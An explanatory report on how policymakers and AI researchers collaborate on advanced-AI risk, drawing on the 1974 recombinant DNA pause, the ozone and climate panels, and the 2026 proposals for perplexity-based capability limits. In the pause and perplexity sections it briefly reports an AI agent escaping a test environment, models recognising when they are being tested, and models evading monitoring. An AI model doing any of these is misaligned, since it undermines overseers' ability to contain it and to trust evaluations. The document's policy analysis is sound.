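# Collaboration between policymakers and AI researchers on the risks of advanced AI

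## What collaboration means and how to judge whether it worked

Collaboration between policymakers and AI researchers is joint work to help governments understand and limit the risks of advanced AI. Researchers know how the systems work and fail, and policymakers have the power to require disclosure, fine companies and ban practices. For example, a researcher who finds a dangerous flaw in one company's model needs a minister to order its rivals to check their own models for it, and the minister often needs the researcher's help to judge whether the flaw is serious.

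A policymaker is a legislator, minister, regulator or other official who can make, change or enforce public rules. An AI researcher is someone who studies or builds AI systems, whether at a university, company, independent evaluator or government institute. Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day and the more capable ones that people expect to follow. This definition moves with the technology, so a 2018 warning and a 2026 statute can both concern advanced AI but refer to very different systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Definitions of AGI differ, so a law that took effect only once AGI existed would first need an agreed way to recognise it. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* lists AGI alongside "strong AI", "human-level AI", "superintelligence" and eight other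 terms.

Companies hold most of the knowledge about advanced AI. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), covers 95 notable models from 2025, hand-picked by the research group Epoch AI. Companies made 87 of them and universities made one; the rest were joint or other projects. Developers released 80 of the 95 without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the amount of training data or the length of training for several of the largest models. So a professor who advises a parliament may be partly guessing about the systems it wants to regulate. The people who know most work for a small number of firms that have a stake in the rules.

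### Where the call for collaboration came from

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) contain an early and very basic version of the idea. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, drew up the 23 principles through a conference it organised at Asilomar in California. The third, under the heading "Science-Policy Link", is a single sentence: "There should be constructive and healthy exchange between AI researchers and policy-makers." It doesn't specify a forum or assign anyone a duty, which may have made it easier for the more than 5,700 people who have signed the principles to accept.

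A year later, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) gave a reason for collaboration. The first of its four recommendations was that policymakers should work closely with technical researchers to investigate, prevent and mitigate deliberate misuse of AI. The report covered only such misuse, not AI risk in general, and only technology that already existed or might plausibly exist within five years. Its 26 authors came from Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and elsewhere, and they built on a workshop held in Oxford in February 2017.

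Brundage and colleagues called for collaboration because they worried about two problems that reinforce each other. Policymakers without much technical understanding write poor rules. Researchers keep their distance for fear that talk of malicious use will tarnish their field, reduce its funding or bring on premature regulation, and policymakers then understand even less. The paper asked researchers to approach the relevant people whenever they could foresee a harmful application. It asked policymakers to avoid measures that would impede research unless the benefits were commensurate, so the 2018 version of the call also recommended limits on regulation.

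The researchers' half of that problem has changed considerably since then. Stanford HAI counted 5 witnesses at AI-related hearings of the US Congress in 2017 and 102 in 2025. Between the 2017–2018 Congress and the one that began in 2025, the share of witnesses from companies rose from 13% to 37%, while the share from universities fell from 26% to 15%. Reluctance to engage is no longer the obvious difficulty, at least for companies. But Alayande, a researcher at the Global Center on AI Governance, described the disconnect between researchers and policymakers as the biggest gap identified at an AI policy summit in Stockholm, and complained that such summits too often leave out legislators. The gap can persist even though contact has grown, because much of that contact is between legislators and companies.

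### What counts as collaboration

Collaboration is repeated joint work by policymakers and AI researchers that shapes a public decision, or that both sides undertake in order to shape one. The definition includes failed attempts because leaving them out would make the record look much better than it is. Four familiar activities fall outside the definition, although each can lead to collaboration or run alongside it.

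Lobbying is the hardest to separate from collaboration, because it is also repeated and aimed at public decisions. The AI company Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Its lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and White House officials, and it lobbied on issues including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). But lobbying isn't joint work, in which either side may find out that it was wrong. A lobbyist arrives with a client's position and succeeds by moving the official toward it. The boundary is blurry in practice, since the same company can lobby a government and help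 it test a model.

In a public consultation, officials publish a question, anyone may answer, and the officials then decide alone. The White House ran one in early 2025, when it invited written comments on the AI Action Plan it published that July. The people who commented had no further part in the work and no chance to see how officials understood their comments.

A single hearing brings researchers and legislators together for a few hours. Legislators can learn from it, but they cannot easily return the following week with questions they failed to ask. Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* describes a hearing on March 3, 2026, at which industry witnesses told a Senate subcommittee about AI in healthcare, manufacturing and robotics.

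An open letter need not involve a policymaker. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published one calling on AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. The letter has gathered 31,810 signatures, and whatever effect it had came through publicity.

Six forms of joint work do fit the definition, some of them only when officials take part from early on:

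- In a self-imposed pause, researchers stop a line of work that they consider risky and use the time to write safety rules, which governments may later adopt.
- An assessment panel is a group of appointed experts who review what is and is not known about a question that governments face.
- Advisers in government are researchers who work inside or alongside a legislature or ministry and answer technical questions as they come up.
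- In joint testing, a government institute and a company examine a model together, often before the company releases it.
- In joint drafting, officials and outside experts write the text of a rule, standard or code together.
- Contacts between rival states bring together scientists and officials from countries that distrust each other, frequently in private, to work on dangers that they share.

### Three tests of the advice

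Three of the tests for judging such work come from research on the environment. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, studied water management in the United States, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. They asked why scientists so often produce information that nobody uses while decision makers go without the information they need. They concluded that scientists had focused on credibility and neglected salience and legitimacy.

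Information is credible when its audience perceives it as scientifically plausible and technically adequate. Most audiences cannot check this, so they rely on proxies such as who took part, which organisations backed the work, and whether the process looked like science or a contest of interests. In AI even experts rely on proxies, because they cannot rerun an experiment on a model whose code and data they have never seen. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, argue that fast publication and weak standards for repeating results leave policymakers with very noisy evidence. They also argue that this noise favours regulatory capture, the steering of public rules toward the interests of the industry they are meant to govern.

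Information is salient if it bears on a choice the audience faces. Cash and colleagues give the Global Biodiversity Assessment as a cautionary example. Its intended readers, the governments that had joined the Convention on Biological Diversity, had little interest in the questions it addressed and largely ignored it. Salience also depends on timing, since a finding can arrive before anyone has a decision to make or after they have made it. Timing is unusually difficult for AI because policymakers who act early must rely on weak evidence, but if they wait for strong evidence they may act too late.

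A process is legitimate if its audience sees it as unbiased, fair, and respectful of the values and interests of the people it affects. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, participants from developing countries began to question why the process included so few scientists and perspectives from their part of the world. Better climate models would not have resolved this complaint, because it was about who took part.

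Each audience judges all three for itself, so a technology ministry can accept a document that a trade union rejects. Cash and colleagues also found that each quality has a threshold, and that advice that falls short on one tends to fail however well it does on the others. They repeated the argument in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), the best-known source for the three tests, which drew on more than 30 case studies according to *Volcano alert level systems*. None of this evidence comes from AI. The mechanism seems general enough to apply there, though the thresholds may well be different.

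Raising one quality can lower another. If officials help choose the research questions, the answers become more useful to them, but outsiders may suspect that politics influenced the science. Excluding officials makes the work look more independent, but it may then fail to address the decision they face. Alayande reports that AI policy researchers disagree about this too, and some fear for their neutrality if government takes part. The trade-off is sharper for a panel of AI company engineers, which would probably have the best technical information available, but much of the public would have good reason to distrust how it was chosen.

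### Three tests of the result

Advice can do well on all of these tests without changing anything. Three further tests cover results: whether a decision changed, whether harm fell, and whether both would have happened anyway.

The record sometimes shows whether collaboration changed a decision, as when a clause appears in a bill after the experts proposed it and in no earlier draft. More often, influence is diffuse. *Experimentation at the interface of science and policy*, a study of policy experiments, distinguishes concrete use, where findings directly alter a specific decision, from conceptual use, where ideas gradually change how officials think. Concrete use is difficult to demonstrate because so many other things affect a decision, so the study measures decision makers' views instead. That is a reasonable choice for researchers who need data, but a change in officials' views is weaker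 evidence of success than a change in the rules, because an official who thinks differently but makes the same decision has not yet protected anyone.

A reduction in harm is easier to measure for some risks than for others. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), a policy article in *Science*, draws on an international expert assessment to distinguish them. Scams, nonconsensual intimate images and privacy violations were already hurting people, so in principle someone can count cases before and after a new rule. The evidence on AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control was only partial, and experts' predictions differed widely.

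Counting disasters is a poor way to judge a policy meant to prevent rare ones. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year and a good policy halves that chance. The chance of getting through ten years with no catastrophe is about 90% without the policy and 95% with it, so ten such years would be almost no evidence of whether the policy works. The best available substitute is usually an intermediate result, such as a dangerous flaw that testers found and a company fixed before release.

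Enthusiasts for collaboration most often skip the last test, which is whether the outcome would have been different without the researchers. The Lawton Review, a British review of nature conservation, had a marked influence on government policy. People interviewed for *Honest advocacy for nature* credited the review's scientific rigour, but also good framing, the economic case for nature and a favourable policy window. If ministers were already looking for such a report, a different one might have served them as well. Useful evidence includes drafts written before the experts arrived, and neighbouring countries that faced the same problem without the same advice. Comparing only before and after can also make a success look like a failure, because researchers who talk officials out of a bad rule leave the law as it was.

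The two sets of tests can give different results, as an invented case shows. A health ministry asks fourteen researchers how to limit mistakes by AI agents that handle hospital prescriptions. The panel includes university scientists, company engineers and nurses. Outside reviewers check its work. The panel reports two months before parliament votes on a bill, and recommends that every hospital report every error an agent makes. Companies and patients' groups both call the process fair, and the minister quotes the findings in the debate. The report is credible, salient and legitimate.

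Parliament then passes the clause that officials had drafted before the panel first met, which covers only the ten largest hospitals. The error rate does not change over the next two years. The law also gives officials no new information, because those ten hospitals were already reporting errors to their insurer, which shared the figures with the ministry. If officials had read the report and extended the clause to every hospital, and errors had then fallen there while holding steady across the border, the same fourteen people could fairly have claimed success.

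## Researchers who pause their own work and write the first rules

In 1974 biologists paused part of their own research on recombinant DNA, and people have cited that pause as a model for other technologies ever since. The Future of Life Institute held its 2017 AI conference at the Californian site where the biologists had met.

The technique was barely two years old. A scientist cuts a piece of DNA out of one organism, joins it to a small ring of bacterial DNA called a plasmid, and puts the ring into a bacterium, which copies it as it multiplies. Scientists usually used *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to give it DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He shelved the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and settled in people.

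### Seven months without the riskiest experiments

In April 1974 Berg gathered a small group at MIT to answer a request from the president of the National Academy of Sciences. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published their letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in *Science* on July 26. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. One was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other was inserting DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses. The group also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

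Eleven people signed, including Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had done much to invent the technique and were now pausing their own work. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested, but everyone complied. The library calls the pause the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Time's *DOOMSDAY* describes a partial precedent from 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that Germany might use. The attempt collapsed within months because a group in Paris published anyway.

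The meeting opened at Asilomar in February 1975, with about 150 scientists and some lawyers and journalists. The scientists argued for most of four days. Participants later recalled that the lawyers changed the mood on the last evening, when they explained that researchers could be liable if a laboratory worker fell ill. The next day a large majority voted to replace the pause with graded precautions. The organisers set these out in the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975). Its central principle was that containment should match the estimated risk of the experiment. A few experiments, such as copying DNA from the most dangerous germs, were still to be postponed.

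By then, NIH had created the committee Berg's group wanted, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. It first met the day after Asilomar ended and spent more than a year turning the principle into detailed guidelines, which NIH issued in June 1976.

### How the 1976 guidelines worked

The guidelines combined two kinds of barrier. Physical containment concerned the room and had four levels:

- P1 was an ordinary laboratory with open benches and careful habits.
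- P2 added restricted entry during experiments, and safety cabinets for work that threw up a lot of droplets.
- P3 added lower air pressure than in the corridor, so that air flowed inward when someone opened the door.
- P4 was for the deadliest germs. Workers passed through airlocks, showered on the way out and handled everything through gloves fixed into sealed cabinets.

Biological containment had three levels, which depended on the strain of bacterium used. EK1 meant K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which already survives poorly in the gut. EK2 meant a strain that geneticists had weakened so that no more than one cell in 100 million could keep the foreign DNA going outside the laboratory. Roy Curtiss at the University of Alabama built an early EK2 strain, which needed nutrients that are scarce in nature and died on contact with bile. An EK2 strain qualified as EK3 once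 further tests, including feeding tests in animals, had confirmed its weakness.

Suppose a biologist in 1977 wanted to find one mouse gene by chopping up all of a mouse's DNA and putting the pieces into bacteria. She would not know what most of the pieces did, and some might come from a tumour virus hidden in the mouse's cells. The guidelines required P3 with EK2 for this experiment. With monkey DNA, she would have needed either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3, because a monkey virus is more likely to infect a person. If she purified the mouse gene before copying it, she could lower the containment by one step.

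In the monkey case, a more secure laboratory could make up for a hardier bacterium. A spilled millilitre might contain a billion cells. With an EK2 strain, only about ten could preserve the foreign DNA outdoors, and only if they escaped the laboratory.

Much of this was guesswork. Nobody had measured whether monkey DNA in a bacterium was more dangerous than mouse DNA, so the committee judged danger by how closely an animal was related to humans. That was a reasonable start, provided that someone later measured the danger.

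### Cambridge, and the loosening of the rules

Each institution that did this work with NIH money had to set up a biosafety committee to check its laboratories and experiments. A 1978 revision required at least a fifth of each committee's members to come from outside the institution.

In Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, Mayor Alfred Vellucci held public hearings, and in July 1976 the city council voted for a three-month halt to P3 and P4 work. The city appointed a review board of residents, most of whom were not scientists. They included a nun who worked as a nurse and a man who ran a heating-oil business. The board questioned scientists on both sides for months. In January 1977 it recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards, and the council wrote this into law in February. The law also covered private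 companies, which the NIH guidelines did not bind.

Meanwhile, researchers were finding that the risks were smaller than they had feared. Volunteers who swallowed K-12 soon cleared it from their bodies. At NIH, Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe tested one of the original worries by putting DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into *E. coli* and feeding the bacteria to mice or injecting them with it. The mice almost never caught the virus. NIH relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978 and several times after that. By the early 1980s most experiments needed little more than ordinary good practice.

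The advisory committee later reviewed proposed human gene therapy trials in public. NIH ended that role in 2019 because the Food and Drug Administration was already reviewing the same trials. It replaced the committee with one that advises more broadly on new biotechnologies. The guidelines and the local committees remain.

The collaboration clearly changed a decision, because NIH based its guidelines on what the scientists had agreed at Asilomar. The case that it reduced harm is much weaker. Nobody is known to have fallen ill from a recombinant organism of the kind people feared in 1974, but the mouse experiments suggest that few people would have fallen ill even without the precautions. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, later dismissed the episode as an overreaction, but by then he could draw on experiments that nobody had done when he signed. The pause itself lasted seven months,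 which seems a short delay for finding out whether the fears were justified, although the strictest rules held up some laboratories for years longer.

### Why the pause held

The pause probably held mainly because the field was small. Relatively few laboratories could do the work, their leaders mostly knew one another, and anyone who broke the pause would have had trouble publishing the results.

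NIH also paid for most American biomedical research, so it could enforce rules without a new law. Congress considered several bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and passed none. In 1981, NIH enforced its rules by cutting off grants to Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without his university's approval.

The pause put little commercial money at risk, but a pause two or three years later would have had to withstand pressure from investors. Stanford applied for a patent on Boyer and Cohen's method in November 1974, during the pause. Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first companies to use the technique, in April 1976, two months before NIH issued its guidelines.

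Finally, the risks could be tested with modest resources. Martin and Rowe needed mice, a well-understood virus and a secure laboratory. Their results gave NIH a reason to loosen the rules other than impatience with them. Researchers could also tolerate strict rules more easily if they expected evidence to change them.

### What Asilomar left out

The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. They could defend this choice because a treaty banning biological weapons had been open for signature since 1972, gene therapy was years away, and a short agenda let a quarrelsome meeting reach agreement in four days. The defence is stronger for ethics, which the advisory committee later took up, than for weapons. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar while their government was starting a secret programme to use the same methods in weapons. The molecular biologists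 at the meeting could hardly have stopped that programme, but their rules protected people only from accidents.

Critics also objected that scientists had judged their own case. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that they were making public policy in private. That was a fair description of Asilomar, where most of those voting wanted to do the experiments. NIH later responded by adding members from law, ethics and public life to its committee. The best reply to the objection is that a board of Cambridge residents with no stake in the research, who were well placed to notice if the Asilomar group had favoured itself, spent months on the question and ended up close to the scientists' own rules.

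### Attempts to pause AI

The March 2023 open letter proposed something similar for AI. Companies would use the six-month pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. If the companies did not quickly agree to pause, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium.

No leading company paused its training. Most of the signers were not running the training they wanted to halt, whereas Boyer and Cohen had paused their own experiments. Elon Musk, who had the means to train very powerful models, signed the letter and launched a new AI company, xAI, the same year.

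Two months later, OpenAI's leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to prevent the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The cost of building it falls every year and more groups are trying to build it, so they thought stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail.

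Companies were more willing to make conditional promises. In an if-then commitment, a developer agrees in advance to add particular safeguards or hold a model back if it reaches a certain dangerous ability. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, notes that sixteen companies signed commitments on frontier safety at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Anthropic's version defined AI Safety Levels modelled on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs, according to *Measuring Agent Capabilities and Anthropic’s RSP* (2025).

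In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. A weakness of such commitments is that a company that keeps them stops while its rivals carry on.

Companies did pause later that year, but they chose when and why. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment. Anthropic then delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the aim was mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) from theft and to improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American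 frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That may well be true, but Anthropic also set the original schedule, so outsiders cannot tell how much the delay set the company back.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei had earlier called for 60 days, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Each company in 2026 decides for itself when to stop and for how long, whereas Berg's group set one pause for everybody in 1974.

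### Whether the conditions of 1974 hold for AI

On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on shared limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before crossing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. They also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control. This is quite different from their position in 2023, although they still want to keep building more capable AI.

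Such an agreement is conceivable because only a handful of companies train frontier models, probably fewer than the laboratories that could recombine DNA in 1974. But these companies compete directly, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that OpenAI will soon find out how hard it is to get them all to agree. An agreement among American companies would also leave out China. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

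No single funder can enforce the limits. NIH could take away a biologist's grant, but frontier AI companies raise their money from investors and customers. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say who would check that companies complied, or what would happen to one that didn't. A law is the most likely substitute for a funder, and Amodei has outlined one that would require risk assessments and outside testing and limit how fast AI could improve itself.

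The condition about money is not met at all. Anthropic announced its delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading, and OpenAI argues for shared rules on the grounds that cautious companies fall behind without them.

AI risks are also harder to test than those of recombinant DNA. Bacteria behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing them, but AI models increasingly recognise tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects this to get worse as models become more capable. A good result may therefore be weak evidence of how a model will behave in use, and companies would have no equivalent of the mouse experiments to show when they could safely raise a limit.

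### Perplexity as a yardstick

Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the shared measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct next word a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of four. Developers often use the logarithm of this number. They call it pretraining loss because they measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict vast amounts of text.

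Pachocki had made the case for it eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which included OpenAI's own scores. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) lists log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for more recent models. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when models reach about 0.68 to 0.7. He wants companies to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before crossing it, such as a better way to monitor models than reading their written reasoning.

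There may not be much time to agree. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, an independent evaluator, examined the scores of 13 OpenAI models. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the older rate but less than five months at the newer one.

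Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss leaves out everything a model gains in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for good results on tasks such as coding. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit based on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

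Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by changing the training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. A limit on pretraining alone would also push them to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

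Comparing companies' models is difficult too. Models process text in pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models split each word into more of them than OpenAI's do. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that this lowers Anthropic's perplexity per token, so a naive comparison would make its models look closer to any limit than they are. Companies could probably fix this by scoring each model per character on the same text, if they could all keep that text out of their training data.

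A harder problem is that nobody knows which dangers come with which score. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, supports publishing the scores but reprints a remark by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. The biologists of 1976 also guessed when they ranked monkey DNA as more dangerous than mouse DNA, but they were looking for a specific hazard, a virus that might infect people, and could design an experiment to test for it.

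Kaplan proposes keeping loss as one measure and adding three others: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to the dangers people worry about, but harder to measure. The effect on AI research would be especially difficult for outsiders to check, because most of the evidence is in the companies' internal records.

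## Scientific panels that assess a risk for governments

Companies that agreed to limit their models would still have to judge which abilities are dangerous, and each has an interest in finding its own models safe. For other risks, governments have relied on panels of outside experts to judge the danger. These experts read published research, decide how much of it to believe, and write a summary that a minister can use. They rarely run experiments for the assessment.

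People who design scientific panels on AI risk usually start from the older panels on the ozone layer and the climate. The climate panel is more famous, but the ozone panels probably have a better record of changing decisions.

### How the ozone panels work

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, two years after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In the first version, developed countries agreed only to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the century.

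The negotiators expected to learn more, so they wrote regular reviews into the treaty. From 1990 governments had to reconsider the limits at least every four years, after hearing from panels of experts. Three panels now do this work:

- The Scientific Assessment Panel studies the atmosphere. It reports every three or four years, and its co-chairs also bring new scientific issues to governments' meetings, according to WMO's *Ozone Assessment Panel Meeting* (2026). The WMO is the UN's weather agency.
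- The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies what extra ultraviolet light does to people, crops and wildlife.
- The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel works out what could replace each chemical, how soon and at what cost.

Many members of the technology panel and its committees come from industry. In the late 1980s, electronics factories washed circuit boards in a solvent called CFC-113. Atmospheric chemists could explain what CFC-113 did to ozone, but only people who knew the factories could judge whether the boards would still work after being washed in something else. So engineers from electronics companies joined the committee on solvents and compared what they had tried. Some companies switched to water or to solvents made from citrus fruit, and others changed how they soldered so that the boards no longer needed cleaning.

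Companies could exaggerate how hard it was to give up chemicals they relied on. The main protection was that rivals sat on the same committees, so an engineer who called a change impossible might be talking to someone who had already made it. Edward Parson argues in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), a history of the treaty, that companies sent good people partly because those people learned so much from one another.

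The experts also work closely with negotiators. At a meeting in July 2025, they supported delegates who were negotiating draft decisions, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental talks. This contact makes the panel much less likely to work on questions that delegates don't need answered.

### Stricter limits without a new treaty

Governments can change the Montreal Protocol in two ways. To add a new chemical, they need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. To tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list, they can use an adjustment, which enters into force automatically, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) explains. If governments cannot agree on an adjustment by consensus, a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries can impose it on everyone, though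 they have never needed to vote.

Governments used adjustments to make the CFC limits much stricter within five years. In 1989 the technology experts reported that countries could cut CFC use by at least 95% by 2000, and the next year governments agreed to end it by then. In 1991 the panel reported that developed countries could end their use in the mid-1990s, and in 1992 governments moved those countries' deadline to the start of 1996. Apart from a few essential uses, developed countries therefore gave up new CFCs more than two years before their original deadline for halving them.

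Amendments take longer. In 2016, governments meeting in Kigali agreed to add hydrofluorocarbons to the treaty. These chemicals replaced earlier refrigerants and do not harm ozone, but they warm the climate strongly. By July 2026, 25 of the treaty's 198 parties had still not ratified the amendment.

The adjustment procedure may be the part of the ozone model most useful for AI. A law could fix the purpose of a safety test and let a regulator raise the required standard whenever an expert panel found a higher one feasible. Legislators would have to agree in advance not to vote on each change, which is a lot to ask when the technology is worth so much money.

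### How much credit the panels deserve

Countries have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which runs the treaty's meetings. The latest full scientific assessment, from 2022, projected that if current policies stayed in place, the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives these dates.

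The recovery may take up to a decade longer than that because of space debris and emissions from feedstocks, the chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals, according to research reported in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The treaty exempts feedstocks on the assumption that only 0.5% of the amount produced would escape, as Reimann, Western and colleagues explain in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026). In November 2025 governments postponed a decision on feedstocks, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). Regular assessments make it easier to find mistaken assumptions like the one about feedstocks, but governments still have to act on the findings.

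A single year's ozone hole is weak evidence for or against the ozone layer's recovery. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979, but the Ozone Secretariat reports that scientists attribute its size mainly to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica. Ozone levels inside the hole stayed higher than in the worst years of the early 2000s.

It is unclear whether CFCs would have disappeared without the panels. A few companies made most of the world's supply and had the skills to make replacements. In March 1988, before the technology panel had written anything, DuPont, the largest of these companies, announced that it would stop making CFCs. But DuPont's decision came days after an international group of scientists reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, so an assessment seems to have influenced that decision too.

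Where substitutes are lacking, the same panels have achieved much less. Aircraft still carry halon 1301, an ozone-depleting gas that puts out fires, because nobody has found an effective alternative. At a meeting in July 2026, Lesotho proposed that the panels provide information on nitrous oxide, which it called the last ozone-depleting substance the treaty does not control. A large share of nitrous oxide emissions from human activity comes from fertilised soil, and farmers cannot simply switch to another product. Lesotho withdrew the proposal during the meeting.

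So substitutes look close to necessary. But companies had little reason to develop them until governments set limits, and each tighter limit made the market for them larger. Parson describes a loop in which the experts reported what was feasible, governments required it, and companies then found that they could do more. The panels probably contributed most by speeding up this process, since few governments could have worked out on their own how quickly a dozen industries could change.

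The panels have less influence over funding. In May 2026 the technology panel estimated that the fund which helps developing countries comply would need between $1.282 billion and $1.755 billion for 2027–2029. Canada, Japan, the EU and the US wanted more realistic figures based on countries' actual consumption, and the US complained that the panel was estimating the cost of "maximalist" scenarios. Governments asked for a supplementary report, and in November they settled on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years.

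The nearest equivalent in AI to a replacement coolant is a safeguard, such as a more secure environment for testing AI agents. There is no exact equivalent, because the abilities that make a model dangerous are often the ones that customers pay for. Engineers from competing companies could tell a panel which safeguards already work and what they cost, and they could probably spot a rival who was exaggerating the difficulty of adopting them.

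### How the climate panel works

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments a much larger role. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set it up in 1988, and it has 195 member governments.

Governments first approve an outline of each report. Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, and the IPCC's bureau, a group of scientists elected by the governments, chooses among them for expertise and for a spread of regions. The IPCC does not pay the authors. Outside experts review the first draft, and both experts and governments review the second. The 2021 report on the physical science of climate change had 234 authors, who had to address more than 78,000 comments.

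Authors also follow rules about how to express uncertainty. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. Where they cannot give a probability, they state a level of confidence based on the strength of the evidence and how far experts agree. These terms let ministers who don't understand the physics see when the case is getting stronger. The IPCC called it "likely" in 2001 that people had caused most of the recent warming, "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely", or at least 95%, in 2013.

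The same words would be harder to use for AI. Climate scientists have long temperature records and models based on well-tested physics. Nobody has a comparable basis for estimating the probability that people will lose control of an AI system by 2035, so a panel that called this outcome "unlikely" might be reporting little more than its members' intuitions. The confidence scale would be easier to apply, since it would at least let a panel distinguish a finding that many laboratories have repeated from one that rests on a single company's tests.

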